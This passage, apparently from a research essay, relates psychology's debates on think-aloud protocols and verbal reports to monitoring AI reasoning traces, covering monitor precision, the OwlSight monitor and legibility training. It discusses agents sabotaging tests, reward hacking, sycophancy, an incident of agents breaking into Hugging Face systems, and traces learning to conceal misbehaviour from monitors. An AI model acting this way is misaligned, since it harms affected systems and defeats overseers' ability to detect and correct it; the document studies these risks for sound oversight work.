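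The 97% agreement is good enough to support a claim about how often GPT-5.4 includes the steps. The 15% matters more for finding assessments that skip a step, because the study gives little evidence that the students could recognize such assessments.

When a label is rare, kappa can depend on a single trace. In Pradhan and Goley's check, the model and the person agreed on 98% of traces about conflicts of interest. Their kappa was 0.49, but it would have been 0 if the model had missed the one trace they both marked.

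### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 for such lopsided data. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that coders guess only on some segments, and he estimates how many from how evenly they use the codes. If π is the average share of segments that get a particular code, his estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the codes are split evenly and close to 0 when one of them is nearly universal. Two people guessing between two codes match half the time, so

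pe = ½ × 4π(1 − π) = 2π(1 − π).

For the law students, π is 13/720 and pe is about 0.035. AC1 is therefore (0.969 − 0.035) / (1 − 0.035), or 0.97, compared with a kappa of 0.14 from the same codes.

Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa penalizes coders when a model nearly always includes a step, which the coders can't control. Critics reply that an uneven split doesn't rule out guessing. If the three students had each randomly marked 1.8% of the steps as missing, without reading the assessments, they would have agreed 96.5% of the time. Their kappa would have been about 0, but their AC1 would have been 0.96, close to the 0.97 they actually scored.

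The critics seem right when the rare code is the one that matters, as it usually is in monitoring, because AC1 mostly reflects agreement about the common code. Researchers can avoid the dispute by reporting the counts and the agreement on each code separately, as with the 15% and 98% above.

### How many alarms are correct

The same imbalance determines whether a monitor is usable. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 contains a plan to sabotage a test, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. On 100,000 traces, the monitor would produce the following results.

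| | Plan present | No plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 4.5% (95 of 2,093). Its codes are right for 98% of all traces, but someone reviewing its alarms would dismiss about 21 false alarms for every real plan. In a test set where half the traces contained a plan, its precision would be 98%.

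Catching the last five plans would hardly help, since precision would still be under 5%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, and a specificity of 0.999 would bring precision to nearly 50%. But to be 95% confident of that specificity, a developer would have to run the monitor on about 3,000 harmless traces with no false alarms.

A precision of 4.5% may still be useful, because reviewers have only 2,093 traces to read instead of 100,000, and those contain 95 of the 100 plans. They could also pass the flagged traces to a second monitor. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 90 of the real plans and 40 of the false alarms, raising precision to 69%. The gain would probably be smaller if the two monitors were similar models.

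In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's later analysis, which found that a monitor reading the traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Whether the team would have acted on the alert depends partly on how many false alerts it was getting.

### Scoring a monitor

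*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of test for how much a monitor can learn from a model's traces. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the model's behaviour. In a process test, the monitor has to identify which method the model used to solve a problem. In an outcome-property test, it has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

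They score the monitor by G-mean², which is its sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. A monitor that never raises an alarm would correctly classify 99.9% of the traces in the sabotage example, but its G-mean² would be 0. One that tosses a coin would score 0.25. The measure doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, which makes results from different test sets easier to compare. For the same reason, the monitor in the example would score 0.93 even though fewer than one in twenty of its alarms are correct. Developers who plan to act on alarms also need to estimate precision, using the prevalence they expect in real use.

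### A monitor that takes the definition as input

Yan and colleagues built OwlSight, a small monitor that reads the task, the trace and a written definition of the target behaviour. The definition specifies what to look for and when to code it as "applied" or "not applied". To count as "applied", the target normally has to shape the model's reasoning or behaviour, and a mere mention is coded as "not applied". The definition therefore settles the question on which Young's classifiers differed.

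One trace in the training data uses Euler's theorem to find the hundreds digit of 2011²⁰¹¹. The correct code is "applied" if the definition describes Euler's theorem and "not applied" if it describes a binomial expansion, even though the trace's answer is right.

Yan and colleagues tested OwlSight on 15,971 traces in 11 categories, including sycophancy, sabotage and privacy leaks. They wrote specific and general definitions. For sycophancy, a specific definition might be that a particular authority's remark moved the model towards answer B, and a general one might be that the model gives in to outside pressure. The scores below are average G-mean² values, multiplied by 100.

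| Monitor | Specific definitions | General definitions |
|---|---|---|
| OwlSight | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| Grok-4.6 | 66.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

A monitor with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.83 would score about 69. If the behaviour appeared in 1 trace in 1,000, roughly 1 in 200 of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

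The wording of the definition can matter more than the choice of monitor. In one of Guan and colleagues' intervention tests, a hint experiment on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 99.5 with the specific definition and 27.6 with the general one. OwlSight scored 100 with both, but it had been trained on similar sycophancy traces from the model that wrote the test traces. It scored between 75 and 88 on sycophancy traces from two models whose traces it had not been trained on.

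More detailed definitions don't always improve a monitor's score. For reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, OwlSight scored 18 with specific definitions and 41 with general ones. A coin toss would score higher than 18, but the monitor wasn't necessarily guessing. Yan and colleagues used one cut-off for all the categories, and a monitor that ranks traces fairly well can still score badly if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

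The meaning of "applied" also varies. For instruction following, the correct code is determined by checking the model's final answer, which OwlSight isn't given. A trace counts as "applied" if the answer follows every instruction, even when the trace barely discusses them. OwlSight scored only 39 on instruction following with either kind of definition, perhaps because it had to predict whether the model would succeed instead of identifying something in the text.

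Yan and colleagues also gave OwlSight the same traces with a correct definition and then with one that didn't apply. The correct definition got the higher score in 94–100% of the comparisons, depending on the category, and small changes in wording made little difference. For sabotage, however, the average score was 1.00 with the correct definition and 0.83 with the wrong one. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore raise many false alarms for sabotage, so a developer who writes a new definition also has to test where its cut-off should be.

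## Whether thinking aloud changes thinking

A badly worded definition can mislead a monitor such as OwlSight, but it can't alter a trace that the model has already finished. Psychologists, however, get a protocol only by asking a person for it, and the request may change the thinking they want to record. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), whether this happens depends mainly on what the experimenter asks people to say.

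### Three levels of verbalization

The theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might hold "45", "7" and a carried 3, and later the intermediate product 315. Each new step uses what short-term memory holds at that point. Highly practised steps, such as adding 3 and 4, leave only their results there, so people can't report how they did them.

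| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | says what is already in words | "carry the 3" | none |
| 2 | puts other content into words | "Move 7 up", about a tile in a sliding puzzle | slower, but the same steps |
| 3 | selects, explains or infers | a driver reports every traffic hazard, or a player gives a reason for every move | different steps |

At level 1, speaking adds nothing to short-term memory, so the next step uses the same information. At level 2, finding the words takes time, but they describe something the person was already attending to. If the task is demanding, people may stop talking, which leaves gaps in the protocol. At level 3, people have to look for information they would otherwise have ignored, which then enters short-term memory, where later steps can use it. Only level 3 should therefore change the course of someone's thinking.

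The level is hard to establish because it depends on how a person holds the content in mind, which nobody can observe. Ericsson and Simon suggest treating an unexpected effect of verbalizing as a clue to what the person was doing. This is sensible, but it also lets the theory's defenders dismiss almost any bad result by concluding that the participants weren't really at level 1 or 2. Tests are most informative when researchers decide on the level beforehand.

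The early experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit their predictions. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked silently. The groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Ericsson and Simon predict this result for level 2 verbalization, which applies here because the letters were pictures that are easy to describe.

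Gagné and Smith tested a level 3 instruction in 1962. They had some people give a reason for every move in Tower of Hanoi puzzles with two to five disks. These people needed fewer moves and later did much better on a six-disk puzzle. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment in 1971 and added a group that gave their reasons silently. This group improved as much as the one that spoke, so the improvement seems to come from thinking of reasons, whether or not they are spoken. Chi relied on the same effect when she prompted students to explain a textbook.

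In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies comparing people who verbalized with people who worked silently. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of instruction tended to make people slower.

An average effect close to zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a study in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of figures. Younger adults didn't gain, and thinking aloud made no difference on the study's other tasks, which included mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they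 found no evidence for this.

### Predictions that failed

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) chose two tasks on which the theory predicted that thinking aloud wouldn't change people's thinking and two on which it predicted that it might. The first two used words or numbers and didn't overload memory. The other two were adding three three-digit numbers, where people have to remember partial results, and Raven's matrices, where they have to turn pictures into words to think aloud. Each of 24 students did one task silently, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report after each problem.

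| Task | Prediction | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| anagrams | safe | no reliable change | +44% |
| choosing between gambles | safe | +20 points | +22% |
| adding three numbers | at risk | −14 points | +7% |
| Raven's matrices | at risk | no reliable change | +7% |

The theory correctly predicted the results for the anagrams and the addition, but not for the other two tasks. In the gambles task, students might have to choose between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is worth slightly more on average ($2.32 against $2.21), but working that out takes tedious multiplication. Russo and colleagues speculate that people were less willing to take shortcuts when an experimenter could hear them.

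Only six students did each task in each condition, so a couple of people who were unusually good at gambles could explain part of the 20-point difference. Still, Russo and colleagues seem right to recommend including a silent group and comparing accuracy and time, because researchers can't yet predict from theory which tasks thinking aloud will affect. They also advise against abandoning protocols, which they consider the richest source of information about a person's thinking.

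### Insight problems

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, looked for a kind of thinking that talking would disrupt. They studied insight problems, where people tend to get stuck until the answer suddenly occurs to them. In one, people see a triangle of ten coins and have to turn it upside down by moving three. Schooler and colleagues thought that finding the answer depends on memories becoming active outside awareness, and that talking keeps people's attention on the approach they can already put into words.

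In their first two experiments, students stopped after two minutes on each problem and either wrote down their strategies or did a crossword. The writing group solved 36% of the problems in the first experiment, and the crossword group solved 46%. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment (37% and 48%). That experiment also included a group that worked without interruption and solved 51%, so the crossword group's advantage didn't come from having a rest.

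Ericsson and Simon could accept these results, because asking people for their strategies is close to a level 3 instruction. Ericsson (2002) replied by stressing that his and Simon's procedures let people express their thoughts freely. This reply is less convincing for the third and fourth experiments, in which students simply thought aloud. In the fourth, the success rate on insight problems was 35 percentage points lower for students who thought aloud than for silent students, but the two groups did about equally well on logic problems.

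That is a large effect, but it comes from only three insight problems and three logic problems. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty point out in *Verbalization and problem solving* that at least two of the insight problems were spatial, while the logic problems were mostly verbal. Talking might therefore have interfered with picturing things rather than with insight. The instructions also told students to say "anything you read", which may have encouraged them to reread the problem and made their first interpretation harder to give up.

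To separate the two explanations, Gilhooly and colleagues gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial non-insight and verbal non-insight. Half the students thought aloud.

| Type of problem | Problems on which the think-aloud group did worse |
|---|---|
| spatial | 14 of 16 |
| verbal | 3 of 16 |
| insight | 9 of 16 |
| non-insight | 8 of 16 |

The effect of thinking aloud depended on whether a problem was spatial, not on whether it needed insight. This result comes from a much better sample of problems and makes a special effect on insight less likely. It doesn't fully support Ericsson and Simon, who expected describing images to slow people down without changing their thinking. But the students had only four minutes per problem, so slower thinking could also have lowered the number they solved.

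A three-minute limit on each trial also complicates the Game of 24 study, in which Wurgaft and colleagues had 60 people play silently for comparison. The silent players solved 53% of their problems, and people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same problems (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average of 118. The two groups found much the same problems hard, which suggests that they reasoned in similar ways.

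Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that a non-significant difference like this can't show that thinking aloud is harmless. Researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and check whether the data rule out anything larger. The Game of 24 result would probably fail such a test if the limit were strict, because a rough calculation from its p-value gives a 95% range from no loss to a loss of about 8 points.

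Psychologists mostly agree that thinking aloud takes time and that explaining changes performance. They still disagree about which tasks plain thinking aloud affects, and why.

### Reading, prompting and training

With models, reactivity can mean quite different things, depending on what the researcher does.

Coding a finished trace cannot change it. But a program that codes a trace and acts while the model is still writing helps determine how the trace ends. Belkhiter and colleagues, for example, built one to stop models that had already found the answer.

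Asking a model to write out its reasoning can change its answer. Because a model's trace serves as working memory, even a plain request to reason step by step does more than a level 1 instruction does for a person. It usually helps on hard problems but can also do harm.

The human experiments offer some guidance about where written reasoning might make models perform worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that people do worse on when they verbalize, such as recognizing a face. Written reasoning made models worse on some of these tasks but not all, which is unsurprising given how differently models and people remember things.

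Other tests also give mixed results. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on commonsense questions and found that extended reasoning helped them understand what a speaker meant in a social situation but hurt them on some other kinds of question, including ones about simple physics. On those, a model's first answer was sometimes right, and further reasoning gave it a chance to go wrong.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on theory-of-mind tasks, which require inferring what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length caused some of them, though hard questions could also have caused both longer reasoning and failures.

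Researchers can use a control like Russo's silent group to test any extra instruction they give a model. If a prompt asks for a confidence rating after every step, for example, they can run the same questions without that request. Double and Birney found that asking people to rate their confidence after each puzzle helped those who already believed in their reasoning ability and hurt those who didn't. Similar effects appeared when people rated their confidence in something irrelevant to the puzzle, such as whether two squares were the same colour.

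Switching off a model's reasoning is a less exact counterpart to the silent group, because a silent person can still think, while a model without a trace has nowhere to write out intermediate steps. The comparison shows how much written reasoning contributes, but not what the model would have done "naturally".

### Training on the codes

Training can change the content of all a model's later traces. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing a model for undesirable reasoning can reduce how often its traces reveal an intention to misbehave, without stopping the misbehaviour. The human experiments have no close parallel, since an instruction affects one session and the experimenter doesn't reward thousands of protocols for lacking a particular kind of remark.

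Suppose an agent sabotages its tests in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 45 of them with no false alarms. The developer then penalizes every trace the monitor flags. After training, the monitor flags only 5 runs in 1,000.

| | Runs with sabotage | Share caught | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| After training, if the agent sabotages less | about 6 | 90% | 5 |
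| After training, if its traces reveal less | 50 | 10% | 5 |

The flags can't distinguish the two outcomes, so the developer would have to look at something else, such as the files the agent changed. An old sensitivity figure won't help, because the developer measured it on traces from before the training.

Rewarding a code that sounds desirable causes the same problem. If developers reward "verify" segments, the model may learn to check its arithmetic or just to write more sentences that look like checks. The share of segments coded "verify" would rise in both cases. Codes that researchers want to use as evidence should therefore stay out of the training reward. Choosing between two versions of a model by their monitoring scores also favours traces that look good, but much more weakly than thousands of rounds of reward do.

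Keeping the codes out takes some care. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions accidental leakage, in which the system that grades a model's answers also receives its traces. The paper itself focuses on rewards that don't match what developers want, which can also make traces harder to monitor.

OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning can itself give a model more control over its trace. Developers therefore need to test their monitors again after training, even if no monitor contributed to the reward.

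*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes tracking this through a chain of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, with an indicator for each. If several indicators get worse together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. A developer can use the indicators to detect a problem without knowing which part of the training caused it.

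### Models that mark their own steps

Developers can train a model to label its own trace as it writes, instead of having a coder label it afterwards. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) did this with three markers in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*. "Answer" introduces the model's current best answer, and is followed by "continue" if the model will go on reasoning or "stop" if it has finished.

To create training examples, Cui and colleagues cut existing traces after each step, told the model it was out of time, and recorded its answer. They inserted these answers into the traces wherever the answer changed, then trained the models to imitate the edited traces. Neither prompting alone nor reinforcement learning got models to use the markers properly.

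| Model | Competition mathematics | Cooking game | Grid with hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 62.5% | 53.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, with markers | 69.2% | 56.7% | 2.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, original | 54.4% | 36.6% | 1.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with markers | 56.7% | 46.7% | 1.3 |

(The first two columns show the share of problems solved or games won, and the third shows an average score.)

Cui and colleagues conclude that the markers don't reduce performance, but the models may still reason differently with them. The markers resemble a level 3 instruction because the model has to state a best guess before it reasons, and everything it writes afterwards can draw on that guess. Higher scores don't rule out a change in reasoning, since giving reasons also improved people's performance on the Tower of Hanoi. A model trained on the same traces without the markers would be a fairer comparison than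 the original model.

Changing how a model reasons may be acceptable if it makes the model easier to oversee. In the grid task, an agent has to reach objects without breaking rules such as "Avoid Water". Language models were poor at judging which moves were safe, but the markers let a simple program find each proposed move and check it against a set of rules. The program recovered a safe move from 80% of the traces that would have ended in an unsafe one, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

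Researchers can also check the "answer" marker by cutting the trace at that point and seeing what the model answers, which makes the marker more trustworthy than most self-reports. A marker for "I am planning to deceive the user" would be much harder to build, because researchers can't get the correct label by interrupting the model. The training examples would therefore contain any mistakes the coders made.

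A marker can describe a model's behaviour without controlling it. When Cui and colleagues replaced "continue" with "stop" on the mathematics problems, the models always stopped. When they replaced "stop" with "continue", the models gave another answer only about a third of the time.

The models learned the markers by imitation, and Cui and colleagues used rewards only to train a separate monitor, so the models had no incentive to mark their steps misleadingly. That would change if a developer later penalized a model whenever its markers revealed an unsafe plan.

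### The case for legible traces

Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers never train the trace, its wording may drift until nobody can read it. This is a good reason to train a model to use plain language, separate its steps and state its current answer. These requirements concern the form of the trace and don't teach the model which intentions to leave out.

A trace's form is hard to separate completely from its content. A grader that rewards clear traces might also give higher scores to traces without confused or embarrassing passages, and those may be the passages that monitoring depends on. Training a model to imitate well-organized examples seems safer than rewarding whatever a grader scores highly, provided nobody has removed the incriminating parts from the examples.

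A legible trace can also contain very little of the reasoning that affects the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important steps look to a reader with how much they affect the result. In one test on 100 examples, a small Qwen model received a hint about the answer. In most of its responses, none of the written steps had much effect on the result, however sensible they looked.

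Developers should therefore judge legibility training by whether it helps a monitor catch misbehavior. They can collect runs from before and after the training where the agent's actions prove it misbehaved, then compare how many the monitor catches from the traces alone. If the traces become easier to read but the monitor catches fewer of these runs, the training has made oversight worse.

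## Nisbett and Wilson's case against verbal reports, and the reply

Asking people to report their thinking can produce a wrong account of it even when the request doesn't change the thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that this often happens when people explain why they did something. People feel that they are describing what went on in their minds, but they may only be working out a plausible cause, as an onlooker might.

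### Reasons that missed the cause

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey and said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

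Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had this effect, but suggested that shoppers may hold off on choosing the first items they see. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest might therefore have described their impression correctly and been wrong only about its cause.

They also relied on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to find several ways of tying them together. The hardest way was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said they had used this hint. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be no help. All of them said that the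 twirling had helped and that the swinging hadn't.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's impact.

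Some of the people Nisbett and Wilson count as wrong about their own reasons were probably right. Students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the share who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%, but the students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". About half of those who gave the expected word would have done so without the cue, so the reasons they gave may well have been correct.

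Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often can't report accurately how something influenced their judgement or behaviour. When they try, they may apply a general theory about what causes what instead of observing their own mental process. Their reports can still be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

Nisbett and Wilson don't claim that people could never report their mental processes more accurately. They didn't interrupt participants in the middle of a decision or train them to pay attention to it. They also admit they chose situations where they expected participants to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

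### Comparing participants with observers

If people get their reasons from general theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should give the same reasons. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, predicted how such facts would influence their own ratings.

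| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good credentials suggest intelligence. On the other three qualities, participants' reports were much closer to the observers' guesses than to the truth.

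The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares averages for only five facts, so the approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.11 runs from −0.86 to 0.91. Averaging can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made some participants like the applicant less and others like the applicant more, and all of them reported this correctly, both the effects and the reports would mostly cancel out in the averages.

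Smith and Miller (1978) also objected to the statistics. They reanalyzed the study and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. They considered the thesis unfalsifiable, and it can explain any result, since it attributes both correct and wrong reports to participants' theories, depending on whether those theories fit. They recommended asking when people have access instead of whether they do.

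*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that a match between participants' and observers' explanations is a confounded test of access. In an example from Nisbett and Wilson's own article, a person hit by a stranger would give that as the reason for disliking him, and any onlooker would say the same. The match doesn't show that the victim had to guess. Peter White published a further critique in 1980 and called it a refutation. These objections undermine the observer comparison as proof that people lack access, but they leave open how much access people have.

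Measuring each person separately is a better approach. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues have people choose between options, such as rental homes, that differ in several ways. They infer from the choices how each person decided, then compare this with that person's own account.

Nisbett and Wilson's standard is still a useful safeguard. They would accept a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation. A report that fails this test may still come from self-knowledge, but it isn't evidence of it.

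### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that their own theory predicts most of these failures. People can report what they are attending to, and often what they attended to a moment ago. In the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers mostly asked people for other information, and did so afterwards.

In one of those studies, people took electric shocks after swallowing a pill said to cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks. The experimenter then told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that they had built radios as teenagers and perhaps got used to shocks. They had not compared themselves with the other group while taking the shocks, so they had no memory of a comparison to report. People asked how a story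 would have affected them without a certain passage also have no such memory.

Ericsson and Simon also blame the delay between the event and the question. This objection is less convincing, since Nisbett and Wilson often asked within seconds. The stockings result fits the first objection better, because the interviewer asked for a cause that shoppers had probably never considered.

Ericsson and Simon point to a neglected detail in Maier's results. People who said the solution came to them in one step didn't report the hint, while everyone who described several steps did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that some people noticed the swinging cord too briefly to remember it. This doesn't explain why others credited the useless twirling weight. They attribute such errors to people filling gaps in their memory by inference, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson had said.

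The best support for the reply comes from reports people give while doing a task. Ericsson and Simon found only one study in which researchers claimed a conflict between such reports and behaviour. Participants sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, participants placed 71.8% of cards correctly but stated a correct or related rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could report.

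However, anyone guessing between two piles is right half the time. If participants knew the answer on a share k of the trials and guessed on the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436.

That is slightly below the share of trials on which they could state a rule. Dulany and O'Connell (1963), who exposed this flaw, also checked each stated rule against the placement that followed. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is strong evidence that people can accurately report simple rules they are actively using, though it is little evidence about whether they can report why they like a stranger.

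The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and plan, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon expect that people can report much the same things. The remaining dispute is whether people are ever aware of the processes that connect these things.

### A report as something to explain

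Ericsson and Simon propose treating a report as data, like a reaction time or an eye movement. A researcher's model of the task has to account for the person's words, but the researcher doesn't have to assume the words describe the process correctly.

Suppose a researcher asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. Someone who says "I used subgoals" may not remember any, because they could easily base that answer on a general idea of how people solve problems. But if they immediately name a specific subgoal that is relevant to the problem and fits other evidence, such as their moves, it is hard to explain the answer without assuming that they remember using it.

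The wording of the question matters too. "Yes" in reply to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is the weakest evidence. A reply that names X when the researcher asks about subgoals in general is stronger, and an unprompted remark about trying to get X first is stronger still. Experimenters already apply this principle when they ask people to state the solution to a puzzle rather than just raise their hands when they have solved it.

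### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came mostly from comparing groups, so it rarely showed that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked 120 people which face was more attractive in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

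Participants noticed the switch at once on only 13% of the 354 trials, and on no more than 26% counting everything they reported later. Many justified a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people who tasted jam or smelled tea noticed no more than a third of the switches.

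Three raters coded the explanations without knowing which ones followed a switch. Their agreement was high, but they found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and of switched ones. Codebook categories such as "confident" or "detailed" can therefore be reliable and still not help to identify a false explanation. Comparing the explanations with the photographs did help, at least when someone mentioned a feature that only one of the faces had.

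In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 people but added a long interview after one of the three switches. While the photograph lay face down, the interviewer asked participants to picture the two faces again and describe how they had looked at them and decided, but never asked why they had chosen as they did.

| | After the interview | After an ordinary "why" question |
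|---|---|---|
| Switched trials | 25 | 48 |
| Noticed at once | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Identified later | 12 (48%) | 11 (23%) |
| Never identified | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

(The paper's methods section gives slightly different totals, 24 and 46.)

People identified 80% of the switches after an interview, compared with 33% without one, even though the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes and gave them time to forget the faces. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the memory is often available but that an ordinary "why" question doesn't prompt people to consult it. They suspect that people instead comment on the picture in front of them.

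The 80% figure is generous because it includes people who picked out the photograph only after the researchers had explained the trick, and because the interviewer had switched the cards and so knew which ones they were. More importantly, someone who notices a switch remembers which face they chose but may not know why they chose it. The study shows that choice blindness depends heavily on how researchers ask, but not that the reasons people gave in the interviews were the real ones.

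### Incomplete reports and inaccurate ones

A verbal report can omit a lot and still be right about everything it includes. Ericsson and Simon give three causes of omissions. The information may never have entered short-term memory, the person may not have said it, or they may have forgotten it by the time someone asked.

Automatic processes are an example of the first cause. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same simple way. When an anagram had several solutions, people chose the one that fitted the pattern, but they didn't report noticing it. They did notice when the scrambling was more complicated. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people solved the simple anagrams too automatically to leave any intermediate steps in memory.

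Pressing for an answer can turn an incomplete report into an inaccurate one. In an experiment with a wheel of fortune, different patterns signalled whether a player would win. One boy could predict the result correctly but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description, which was worse data than his first answer.

The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote in 1945 that a protocol is fairly reliable "only for what it positively contains". A coder who finds no planning in a trace should therefore record "no plan stated" rather than "did not plan". The codebook should also allow "no reason given", so that coders don't have to infer a motive from a vague remark.

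### Codes for content and codes for causes

The main lesson for designing categories is that coding what is written in a trace is safer than coding why the model did something. A specific statement that researchers can check is also stronger evidence than a general one. The sentences below are invented.

| Sentence in a trace | What a coder can record | What the sentence can't establish |
|---|---|---|
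| "I'll change the expected value because the test is out of date." | plans to change the test; says it is out of date | that this is why the model changed it |
| "I considered several approaches." | claims to have considered alternatives; names none | that it considered any |
| "Factoring gives (x − 2)(x − 3), so x could be 2 or 3." | factors the expression and lists two solutions | that the final answer depends on this step |

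Researchers can check the first sentence's plan against the agent's next edit, and its claim about the test against the program's specification. Even if the claim is true, it may not be the agent's reason for the plan. To find out, they would have to run an experiment, such as giving the agent an up-to-date test that it also can't pass.

Detail alone doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, because the people who had received the wrong photograph gave explanations as detailed as everyone else's. A detail is useful when it could be wrong and researchers have something to check it against.

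Monitors should still pay attention to stated motives. An explicit plan to deceive someone is a good reason to investigate, whatever caused it. But a code called "states a plan to deceive" describes the evidence better than "deceptive motive", and coders are more likely to agree on it. An innocent reason deserves more caution, because Nisbett and Wilson would expect a plausible explanation even from someone who didn't know the real cause.

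### Attention and memory in a language model

Ericsson and Simon defend reports made during a task by appealing to their account of short-term memory. In that account, speech and the next step of thinking draw on the same few items (perhaps four), so what people say should reflect the items they are using.

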